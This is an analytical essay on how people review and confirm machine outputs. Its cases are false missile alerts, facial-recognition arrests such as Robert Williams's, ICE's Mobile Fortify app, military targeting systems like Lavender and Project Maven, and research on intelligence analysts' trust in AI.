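The clearest breaches of the tiers were all precautionary. Fighters and a command plane took off in November 1979, bomber crews twice started their engines in June 1980, and Pacific Command launched its command plane. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) defended the bomber alerts because the Air Force no longer kept armed bombers in the air and so had to ready them on any warning, however unlikely, or risk losing them on the ground.

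In the threshold formula, *F* is small here and *M* is enormous. Starting an engine uses some fuel and is easy to reverse. But the total harm from a false alarm also depends on how the other side reacts. Journalists asked what would happen if Soviet officers saw the American alert on their own warning systems, and a US defence official could not rule out a chain reaction. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

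SAC had also been skipping a check of the sensor indications that would have taken almost no effort. Brown reported that they appeared on the same boards as the computer's missile counts. After the June alarms, SAC was to wait for direct sensor data, or for medium or high confidence from NORAD, before raising its readiness, according to *3/6 June False Indications*, a Pentagon talking paper. NORAD also removed the missile counts from its test messages and added a display of what it was sending to the other command posts.

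SAC could make its precautions safer by comparing two displays, and its crews could shut down their engines if the warning was false. An agency that starts collecting someone's phone data as a precaution can't undo the intrusion as easily.

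## Investigative leads and target lists in practice

An arrest or an air strike is even harder to undo, so police forces and armies usually describe a machine's output as the start of an inquiry that people have to finish. In several well-documented American cases, police with a face match barely investigated further. Anonymous officers have said much the same about the use of an Israeli target list, but the Israeli military disputes their account.

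### Face matches as leads

Police facial recognition software compares a face, often from a security camera, with a database of mugshots or driving licence photos. It returns the most similar faces, and an officer or examiner chooses one to investigate. American police departments commonly treat the result as an investigative lead, which gives a detective a reason to look into someone but isn't probable cause, the standard of evidence for an arrest. The detective is supposed to find other evidence, such as a fingerprint or a phone's location, that connects the person to the crime.

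The rule makes sense because a large database will usually contain somebody who looks like the culprit, even if the culprit isn't in it. If the software mistakes one stranger in a million for the person in the picture, a search of 10 million photos will return about ten innocent lookalikes. A detective can check a match by comparing the two pictures, but people are bad at comparing strangers' faces. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014) reports that Australian passport officers wrongly accepted 14 percent of photos that showed someone other than the person in front of them. They would probably do worse with lookalikes that software had picked out of millions of photos.

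The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined records from 23 police departments. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without any other evidence, usually in violation of their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Fortune (2025) adds that in most cases the police also failed to gather basic information such as alibis and ignored contradictory evidence.

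The Post counted eight people whom police had wrongly arrested. In six of the cases, police had relied on problematic witness statements. Near St Louis, for example, a detective used a match to build a case against Christopher Gatlin for assaulting a security guard. A brain injury had left the guard with almost no memory of the attack, but he picked Gatlin from a set of photos.

The figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments, not arrests, so it doesn't show that about two-thirds of arrests after a match lacked other evidence. The Post could also only examine departments whose records were available. However, Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) reports the Post's warning that the eight wrongful arrests are probably a small sample, because most departments don't have to disclose when they use the software.

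Police leaders have tended to blame detectives instead of the technology. In 2023, after officers wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, Detroit's police chief attributed the arrest to poor investigative work. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* takes a similar view of the Post's findings. This defence is partly right, because officers made the arrests, not the software. But it relies on the assumption that detectives' work after a match was independent of the match, which was often untrue in Detroit.

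### How a line-up confirmed the wrong man

In October 2018, somebody stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The shop's security contractor watched the video and sent the police a copy. The following March, the Michigan State Police ran a blurry still from the video through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams, who lived in a nearby suburb, as a possible match. The examiner wrote in the report that the match was only a lead and not probable cause.

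A detective then put the licence photo in a line-up with photos of five other men and showed it to the contractor, who picked Williams. On paper, the police now had a witness as well as a match, but she hadn't been in the shop during the theft and had only seen the video. In effect, she had repeated the software's comparison of the video with the licence photo.

Even a real eyewitness would have added less than it seems, because the software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit, and a witness might pick him for the same reason even if he is innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a match has a 30 percent chance of being right and that a witness would pick the suspect 60 percent of the time if he is guilty. In an ordinary line-up, the witness might pick him 10 percent of the time if he is innocent, so being picked would raise the probability that the match is right to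 about 72 percent. If the resemblance increases that 10 percent to 50 percent, being picked raises the probability only to about 34 percent. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls such a line-up "rigged" and finds that one contributed to every known wrongful arrest from this technology in Detroit.

Officers arrested Williams at home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. By his account, he held the picture of the thief beside his own face during questioning, and a detective said that the computer must have got it wrong. The police could have made that comparison at any time in the previous ten months.

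Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit alleged that the detective had left important facts out of his warrant application, misleading the magistrate. The city also had no policy on facial recognition at the time. The "lead only" warning on the examiner's report could not stop a later document from leaving out the match's limitations. A magistrate who read only that a witness had identified Williams couldn't have known how weak that identification was.

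Detroit settled in June 2024 and agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports. The new rules go further than an ordinary sole-basis rule, under which a match and a line-up would count as two pieces of evidence. ACLU of Michigan lists these terms:

- Police may not arrest anyone based solely on a match, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.
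- They may not hold a line-up on the strength of a match unless independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of colour.
- The city must audit every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

Examiners must also tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that made a search less reliable. The police will notify a prosecutor if the audit finds an arrest made without independent evidence, according to NCJA, an association of criminal justice agencies.

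This is one of the few rules on machine detections that cover where the second piece of evidence came from. In the courier case, the address shared with a suspect's cousin can still be genuine evidence, even though the analyst found it because of the score, since the model didn't create it. A line-up identification gives weaker support because the line-up and the software both measure resemblance.

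There is little public evidence on whether Detroit has complied. The court can enforce the agreement for four years, until mid-2028, but only if it learns of a breach. Wrongful arrests have continued elsewhere. The ACLU of Georgia lists more than a dozen, including those of Angela Lipps, whom US Marshals arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, and Beau Burgess, whom police in Orlando arrested the next month. These cases count against the view of some police supporters that Williams's arrest was an isolated mistake, though they aren't evidence about Detroit.

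### Immigration officers and Mobile Fortify

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) seems to treat a face match as more than a lead. Its officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they stop. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in a statement in Common Dreams that ICE officials had told the committee an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could then ignore evidence of citizenship, even a birth certificate. This is Thompson's account, not a published ICE policy.

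The Immigration Policy Tracking Project describes an official privacy analysis of the app from February 2025. The officer photographs the person, and the app sends the picture to a matching service run by Customs and Border Protection. If that finds no match, the officer can scan the person's fingerprints with the phone's camera and search another database. Fingerprints would be a fairly independent way to test a face match, but in this procedure officers use them only when the face search finds no match.

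404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports a CBP official's testimony about a woman officers detained in Oregon in 2025. The app gave them two different names for her, both wrong. The contradiction showed that something had gone wrong, but a single scan would have given the officers one wrong name and no warning from the app.

CBP developed Mobile Fortify but doesn't treat a match as definitive, according to a coalition letter that EPIC (2025) published. If there is a problem with a match, its officers check other sources, such as federal identity documents. The difference matters because the two agencies often use the technology in different conditions. At an airport, the software typically compares a traveller with a small set of photos of people expected on the flight, and nearly everyone scanned is in that set. In the street, the person may not be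 in the database, in which case any match must be wrong. Error rates from airports are therefore a poor guide to how often an ICE officer will get the wrong name.

The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees both agencies, has defended the app as a lawful tool with a deliberately high threshold for declaring a match. A high threshold reduces false matches, but it is a weak reason to disregard a birth certificate that contradicts the app, because the certificate may be the only sign that the app is wrong. The coalition letter also cites a report that ICE wrongly concluded from "biometric confirmation" that a US citizen could be deported.

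People can't refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photos, including those of citizens, for 15 years, according to the internal document in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. Even a correct result therefore has adverse consequences for the person scanned. Reason's *How DHS Facial Recognition Tech Spread to ICE Enforcement* connects the app's spread to President Trump's arrest and deportation quotas. An officer with a quota has a reason not to question a match, but this connection is not evidence that the quotas caused any particular misidentification.

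### How a detection becomes a target

Armed forces have a more elaborate procedure than the police. In the US version, a detection passes through several hands before anyone fires at what it shows, though the terms and order vary between commands. With the launcher, it would work roughly like this:

1. An analyst confirms that the object is a launcher and compiles a file on it, with its exact location, its function and what stands nearby.
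2. The file goes forward as a candidate target. Other intelligence analysts *vet* it, which means they examine whether the intelligence supports the claim.
3. Planners and lawyers *validate* it. They ask whether a strike would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war, and whether the site is on a list of places that forces may not attack.
4. A unit *nominates* the target for attack, and staff rank it against other nominations.
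5. A commander approves the list, and later staff assess what the strike did.

If the launcher may move or fire within minutes, staff carry out a shortened version of these checks as events unfold.

An unexplained detection probably causes the most trouble at vetting. The vetting analysts can look at the launcher themselves, but they would have nothing to examine if someone nominated the phone's user based on his score. Validation can't make up for this, because a lawyer who asks whether a courier is a lawful target usually assumes that he is a courier.

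The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on the text, which anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People now initiate those actions. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

Another passage suggests that AI may compare data from several platforms to "corroborate veracity of collected information". The comparison can corroborate the information only if the second source is able to contradict the first, the same condition that Detroit now places on line-ups.

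Some targeting experts hope that AI will instead catch human mistakes, for instance by comparing a target file with public maps and flagging discrepancies for a person to review. This use is easier to defend because a false warning that a barracks is a school wastes only a few minutes, while a correct warning could prevent a strike that kills many civilians.

Such a check might have mattered in Minab, Iran, where a strike early in the 2026 war hit a school beside a naval base and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the United States struck the school by mistake and that outdated data had reportedly labelled it a military facility. Neither NDTV nor NOTUS cites an investigation that blames AI. An old database entry can cause such an error without any machine-learning model, and vetting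 is partly meant to catch it.

### Lavender

The closest real case to the courier score is Lavender, a program that Abraham described in *Lavender*, an April 2024 article in the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine. The article relies mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. Their testimony needs to be kept separate from the military's public statements.

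According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known militants. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. The officers said the army knew that the program was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that it sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group or none. Early in the war, the army still gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the program had marked someone. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and called the human role a "rubber stamp" (quoted in Longreads, 2024). Fortune (2024) said it could not verify these claims.

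The public record is less detailed. A 2021 book published under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. proposed a machine that would remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Abraham identified its author as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the unit's data science centre described using machine learning to find previously unknown Hamas members, and said that people made the final decisions. Neither the book nor the lecture establishes how long anyone spent on a target in Gaza.

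The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military maintains that the output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

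Both sides therefore agree that a human approved each target but disagree about what the human did. Logs of how long each review took and how many targets reviewers rejected could settle much of this disagreement, but the military hasn't published any. The officers' account is more detailed than the denial and goes against the interests of the organisation they served in, which is some reason to believe it. But the officers are anonymous and outsiders can't question them, so their figures remain unverified.

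If the figures are right, one officer working without a break could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A 20-second check that looks only for a man's name or voice can catch one kind of error, such as a woman using a militant's old phone, but not a civilian man whose calls resemble a militant's. Catching that would require examining the underlying intelligence, which the officers said nobody had to do.

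The 10 percent figure is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, so it already allows for the base rate, unlike a false alarm rate. But it also depends on who counted as a militant. According to Fortune's account, the examples that engineers used to train the system included civil defence workers. If the people who checked the sample used an equally broad definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct results. Under the threshold formula, striking at a probability of 90 percent makes sense only if killing the wrong person is at most nine times as bad as missing a militant, and that doesn't include harm to other people in the building.

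### What is known about Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to help analysts search drone video for objects such as vehicles and buildings. It has since grown into a set of detection models and a platform, the Maven Smart System, in which staff combine detections with other intelligence and pass possible targets on for approval. Analysts can check an imagery detection by looking at the picture, and this check seems necessary. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and only about 30 percent in snow.

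US Central Command confirmed in 2024 that it had used computer vision from Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked the results. The public evidence on later operations is less specific. NOTUS reports that the Pentagon used AI-powered systems in large operations in Venezuela and Iran, but doesn't name Maven. It also says that Claude, Anthropic's language model, reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

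That would be one attack every 86 seconds, but staff may have had longer than that to check each target, since they may have vetted many of them months earlier and several teams can work at once. "Orchestrate" could mean anything from finding targets to arranging flights. These reports establish that AI was used in targeting, but not which detections became targets, who examined them, or how many those people rejected.

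A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That may be true even if a model strongly influences the choice of targets, because staff who choose from a list of 50 suggested sites will not choose a site the model missed.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a rare outside review of the Pentagon's AI projects by GAO, the congressional watchdog. GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the more than 300 projects, including tools that identify targets. Officials from six had identified risks in using their project in operations. Officials from three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment, though some of the projects were at an early stage. The sample is too small to represent all the projects, but the uncertainty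 about monitoring is worrying. Without monitoring, a commander may have a tool's error rates only from testing, not from combat.

### Directive 3000.09 and target nomination

The best-known US rule on AI and force is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including those that cue possible targets to an operator, so it covers a missile battery that highlights aircraft on a screen.

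Intelligence software that helps put a person or building on a target list, but is separate from the weapon, is not a weapon system, and the 2023 directive sets no procedure for nominating or vetting targets. According to the officers' account of Lavender, a human approved a name and a pilot then bombed a location that people had selected. A US commander who worked this way could probably comply with the directive. The law of war and the targeting process would still apply, but neither depends on whether a machine supplied the name.

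President Trump's NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive by early September 2026. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations" from AI decision support systems. The existing directive mostly doesn't cover such recommendations. There was no sign of a published revision by late October, so it isn't known whether the update covers target nomination.

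The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment. That would extend the standard to planning, but NOTUS notes that the draft doesn't explain what the judgment has to involve. Requiring that reviewers see the underlying intelligence and have time to read it would do more to prevent a repeat of what the officers described.

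### How the reviews failed

| Case | Could a reviewer check the output? | Pressure to be quick | What counted as confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Yes, by checking an alibi or meeting him | None known | A line-up built on the match |
| Mobile Fortify | Often, with identity documents | Arrest quotas | Nothing beyond the match, if Thompson's account is right |
| Lavender, according to the officers | Only by studying the raw intelligence | A very long list and about 20 seconds a name | The target was a man |

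The Williams case shows that a review can fail even without time pressure. Fifteen months passed between the theft and the arrest, so the Detroit police had time to look for separate evidence, but they accepted a second opinion on the same photo. By contrast, American officers with separate sensor data rejected a false warning of a missile attack in minutes.

In the Lavender testimony, the number of names and the difficulty of checking them made each other worse. Properly checking one person's phone records and associates might take a day, so an army with a list of 37,000 names must either leave most of those people alone or approve them as targets without a proper check. Ordering a more careful review of each name would have little effect unless the army also accepted a much shorter list.

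Mobile Fortify raises a different problem, because the person in front of the officer may have a document showing that the match is wrong. More time or better training won't help if the agency lets the officer disregard that document. The remedy is a rule that officers can't act on a match that conflicts with a document until somebody resolves the conflict.

These cases can't show how often reviews fail. When a detective gets a match, confirms the man's alibi and drops the lead, no lawsuit or newspaper story follows, and an army rarely announces that its analysts rejected a target. Many failures also stay hidden, because people may never learn that software led the police to them. Detroit's audit could show how many of the city's warrants lacked independent evidence, but it covers only cases that led to a warrant, so it will leave out every lead that a detective correctly dropped.

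## What analysts and decision-makers say they need

Most of the evidence about police and military practice comes from lawsuits and journalism, so it tends to concern cases that went wrong. Researchers have also asked analysts and senior officials what they would need before relying on a machine's output.

The fullest study is the British report *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024). GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for ministers, commissioned it from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed an invented threat to an election. The officials received assessments that relied on the output of a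 fictitious but technically plausible classification model.

### Events and causes

The officials questioned the AI output much harder than they normally question other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model that nobody could interpret, and they wanted supporting evidence from open or secret sources. A minority also asked how engineers had trained and tested the model and how it had performed in the past.

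They generally trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to determine why. This makes sense because an event usually leaves traces that people can check. If a model reports that 500 social media accounts posted the same message on Tuesday, an official can ask someone to look at the accounts. But if it reports that a foreign government caused this, the official has to rule out other explanations, such as a party's volunteers sharing a slogan. A model that has learned which things tend to occur together may be unable to distinguish these explanations.

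However, a detection can concern events rather than causes and still be uncheckable. Whether the man in the phone records carries messages is a question about events, but nobody can answer it by inspecting the records. An official who generally trusted AI on events might therefore trust the courier score too much.

The officials thought AI output could trigger an investigation or guide further collection but couldn't justify high-stakes action alone, which is close to the usual compromise. They were more willing to trust the output when interpretable, non-AI sources supported it, probably because a source that works differently is less likely to repeat the model's mistake, and because officials know how to question an informant's access or the wording of an intercept. But a second source can reassure people even when it isn't independent, as the line-up in the Williams case did. Hughes and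 colleagues don't report testing whether officials would notice this lack of independence. They do warn that corroborating AI output by hand could cancel out the time saved.

The 16 participants shared one room, so their opinions weren't independent, especially since those with technical expertise led the discussion. Participants may also have behaved differently because researchers were watching. The study left out operational and tactical decisions, and the use of AI to justify investigations or warrants. Its findings therefore apply to briefing ministers about launchers or couriers, but not to deciding whether to strike the launcher or detain the phone's user.

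### When to tell the reader

Participants generally thought that most finished assessments need only state that AI was used. The analyst remains responsible for taking the model's error rates into account, which partly answers McMahon's question about accountability. Technical detail could also overload a minister. One interviewee feared that describing a tool at length would make readers give it more weight and disregard other sources. Another thought that a report "has gone wrong" if it requires any skill or interpretation from its reader. But the officials in the exercise wanted considerably more assurance than a one-line notice would give.

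Hughes and colleagues recommend deciding whether to disclose AI use based on context and how much the output influenced the conclusions, rather than labelling every use. If AI only helped to corroborate a source, mentioning it may complicate the report unnecessarily. Disclosure matters more when an error in the output could invalidate the whole assessment. They leave the exact threshold to future guidance from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

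The test of whether an error would invalidate the assessment works well for both invented cases. The confirmed launcher needs no disclosure notice, but a claim that there were no other launchers probably does. The courier assessment clearly needs one, and adding the address shared with a suspect's cousin wouldn't change that. In this respect the test is better than the "solely" test in the 2024 US framework.

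The study also proposes a way to simplify what readers see. Analysts would receive technical information such as error rates and the origin of the training data. They would reduce this to two ratings, one for the model's accuracy and one for its historic consistency, and then combine those into a single "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would help them choose the probability words and the confidence statement in the assessment.

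A minister could read such a rating quickly, but it could hide important differences. A model can be highly consistent because it makes the same mistake every time. Neither rating accounts for the base rate.

### Annexes, accreditation and briefings

One official said after the exercise, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Others wanted far more technical detail. Hughes and colleagues therefore propose a layered approach, in which the main assessment is always clear to a non-technical reader and a technical annex is available on request. This is sensible, but it relies on readers knowing when to ask. Someone who doesn't know that a model can fail on unfamiliar data is unlikely to request the annex that describes the failure.

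The officials also wanted someone to vouch for the models. At the time, the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems, although the intelligence agencies had their own detailed policies. The study recommends a formal accreditation programme to check that each system meets basic requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and that its biases are recorded. Individual agencies would then use accredited assurance processes to decide whether the system suited a specific problem.

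That division of work would suit the launcher model. A central body could examine its security and training records, but only the agency would know it was about to use the model in snow. Accreditation would also have to expire. The study cites research in which 91 percent of machine-learning models got worse over time as the data they were used on drifted from their training data. Some participants raised the harder problem that a model built for one narrow purpose may have no track record to assess.

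The third proposal is to offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings where the decision depends on AI-derived intelligence. Officials in the exercise considered it essential to have a technical expert in the room. As a warning, the study cites evidence to Britain's Covid inquiry that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, struggled to understand statistics and charts.

Making the briefings optional saves ministers time, but the people who most need one may skip it, and an emergency may leave no time for one. Hughes and colleagues also expect officials to want less assurance as they get used to AI, so briefings may eventually become unnecessary. Familiarity seems a poor reason to stop them, because a minister could read courier assessments for years without finding out how many were wrong.

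### Why analysts gain or lose trust

*Trustable AI* reports early results from a study by two American researchers, Dorton and Harper, who collected nine stories about real events from people with experience of naval intelligence. They used the critical incident technique, in which each participant recalls an event that made them gain or lose trust in a particular tool, and researchers then record which factors appear in each story. Four stories were about gaining trust and five about losing it.

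In one incident, a junior sailor on an aircraft carrier off Virginia reported a dangerous aircraft while the supervisor was briefly away. The officer in charge nearly called the crew to battle stations before realising that the aircraft couldn't be there. The sailor didn't know that the system was set to label each contact as the most dangerous thing it couldn't rule out. The team needed nearly half the deployment to win back the officer's trust.

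Explainability was a factor in eight of the nine stories, and usefulness in six. Dorton and Harper's published study, which covers intelligence work more widely, also found that explainability and performance were the most prominent factors. But their category of explainability includes any understanding of what a system does, how it works and why. The sailor could have avoided the mistake by knowing about one setting, without knowing why the system produced that particular label. In many cases, analysts may need to be told when a system is known to fail, and these results don't show that they need an explanation of every output.

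Other people also influence whether an analyst trusts a tool. In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) examined 30 incidents from the same research. In ten cases, trust depended on whether users or subject experts had helped develop the system. In seven, it depended on who had supplied or labelled the data. One participant complained that the people labelling the training data had to choose an answer even when they didn't know it. In four cases, trust depended on whether someone who wasn't using the AI confirmed its output.

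This method captures real working conditions, but people remember dramatic incidents better than routine ones, and they may trust a tool for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. MITRE (2024), a US research organisation, quotes a user who would trust a tool more if its interface looked "pretty sleek". That helps a designer who wants people to adopt the tool, but a sleeker interface wouldn't make a courier score more likely to be right.

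### Do cues need less explanation than reports?

The 2022 CETaS study of human-machine teaming, by Anna Knack and two co-authors, consulted people involved in intelligence analysis. According to UKAuthority, it recommended different explanations for analysts, data scientists and oversight bodies. It also recommended that analysts help test models and their interfaces, and that agencies offer data science as a support service. *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis*, by Baber, McCormick and Apperley, similarly finds that an explanation depends on what the person giving it and the person receiving it already know.

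These recommendations vary the explanation by reader rather than by task. The evidence that analysts want less explanation for triage than for reporting is mostly indirect. One signals collector in the naval stories was happy with a system as a "tipper", although it was weak at classifying what it found. The collector had learned its strengths and weaknesses and adapted their work to them. The officials in the CETaS exercise made a similar distinction, accepting AI output as a reason to investigate but not as a sufficient reason to act.

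When writing reports, analysts seem to value being able to trace an argument back to its evidence. In *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis*, Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) describe CISpaces, a tool they developed with help from professional analysts. Analysts use it to set out the evidence for and against competing hypotheses, and it records where each item came from. The analysts who evaluated it were interested in using it in their daily work. Its main drawback was that it didn't fit their organisations' existing formats. An analyst could enter the courier score in such a tool, but colleagues would have no reasoning behind the score to examine.

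Hepenstal and colleagues tested how transparency affects analysts' work. Ten intelligence analysts used a system that answers questions in ordinary language in a realistic criminal investigation exercise. The half who could see how the system worked reasoned better about the data and formed better hypotheses. The result is only suggestive, because each group had about five people.

A tested track record seems acceptable for cues, but not as a replacement for other evidence in a high-stakes judgment. One CETaS interviewee thought a record of past uses could help analysts judge a model's accuracy, but the officials in the exercise wanted interpretable corroboration even when they also asked about the model's history. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* argues that tested reliability is an adequate standard for models that identify enemy vehicles, because operators can in principle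 verify the result, but not for language models used in intelligence analysis. By the same reasoning, tested reliability would not be enough for the courier model, even though it is a classifier like the vehicle models.

### The duty to use AI and the duty to explain

British standards require intelligence analysis to be comprehensive. Hughes and colleagues argue that declining to use an available AI tool that demonstrably provides insights other methods can't would breach this requirement. One interviewee warned of an "intelligence failure" if analysts couldn't keep up with the growing volume of data.

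Others start from the analyst's duty to account for a claim. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021) assumes that analysts must be able to explain the evidence behind their claims, though its interviews with six defence analysts did not establish this. Dorton and Harper write that if an analyst explained a finding to a commander by answering ".79", the commander probably wouldn't make a high-stakes decision on it, and they ask why anyone should accept the same answer from a machine. One possible reply is that the commander might accept it from an analyst who had given that answer in hundreds of similar cases and been right 79 percent of the time.

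For most detections, an analyst can meet both duties by using the model to search and other evidence to support the report. The duties conflict when a model finds a pattern too complex for a person to see. Finding such patterns is one of the main reasons to use AI, but there may be no corroborating evidence that a person can interpret. If surveillance finds nothing either way, the phone analyst must either leave out a potentially relevant score or include one he can't explain.

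An analyst could include a model's score suggesting that a man is a courier, give the model's test results, and state that nobody knows what produced the score. He would then be vouching for his description of the model, not for the claim that the man is a courier. Whether that is acceptable depends on how readers use the score, as the court recognised for credit scores in *SCHUFA*.

AI doesn't guarantee comprehensive coverage either. Hughes and colleagues warn that a model could lead analysts to search the same data repeatedly and ignore the rest. An agency that cites the duty of coverage to justify a model therefore needs to measure what the model misses.

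### Caution without a deadline

The people in these studies may be less cautious at work than they were in an interview. An incident in Dorton's study suggests how this happens. A team of analysts needed a month or longer to answer a question correctly, but an AI system produced an estimate much sooner. By the time the analysts finished, people had already "latched on" to the AI's number, and the analysts had to tell them that they'd given their bosses the wrong answer.

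Research from 2025 and 2026 has done little to fill this gap. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, reviewed the evidence in *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025). It remains unclear how analysts use a language model's statements of uncertainty, or whether those statements affect how much they rely on the model, so the laboratory proposes an experiment to find out. *What's Informing Trust and Adoption* (2026) calls for research on how defence experts adopt AI in the workplace. Ellison (2026) argues for training analysts in AI in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, an essay that hasn't been peer reviewed.

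Experiments have measured some effects of deadlines, but mostly on people outside intelligence. CETaS could repeat its exercise with several groups of officials, include an AI output that is wrong, and give some groups ten minutes and no technical expert. It could then count how many officials in each group still insisted on a second source before acting.
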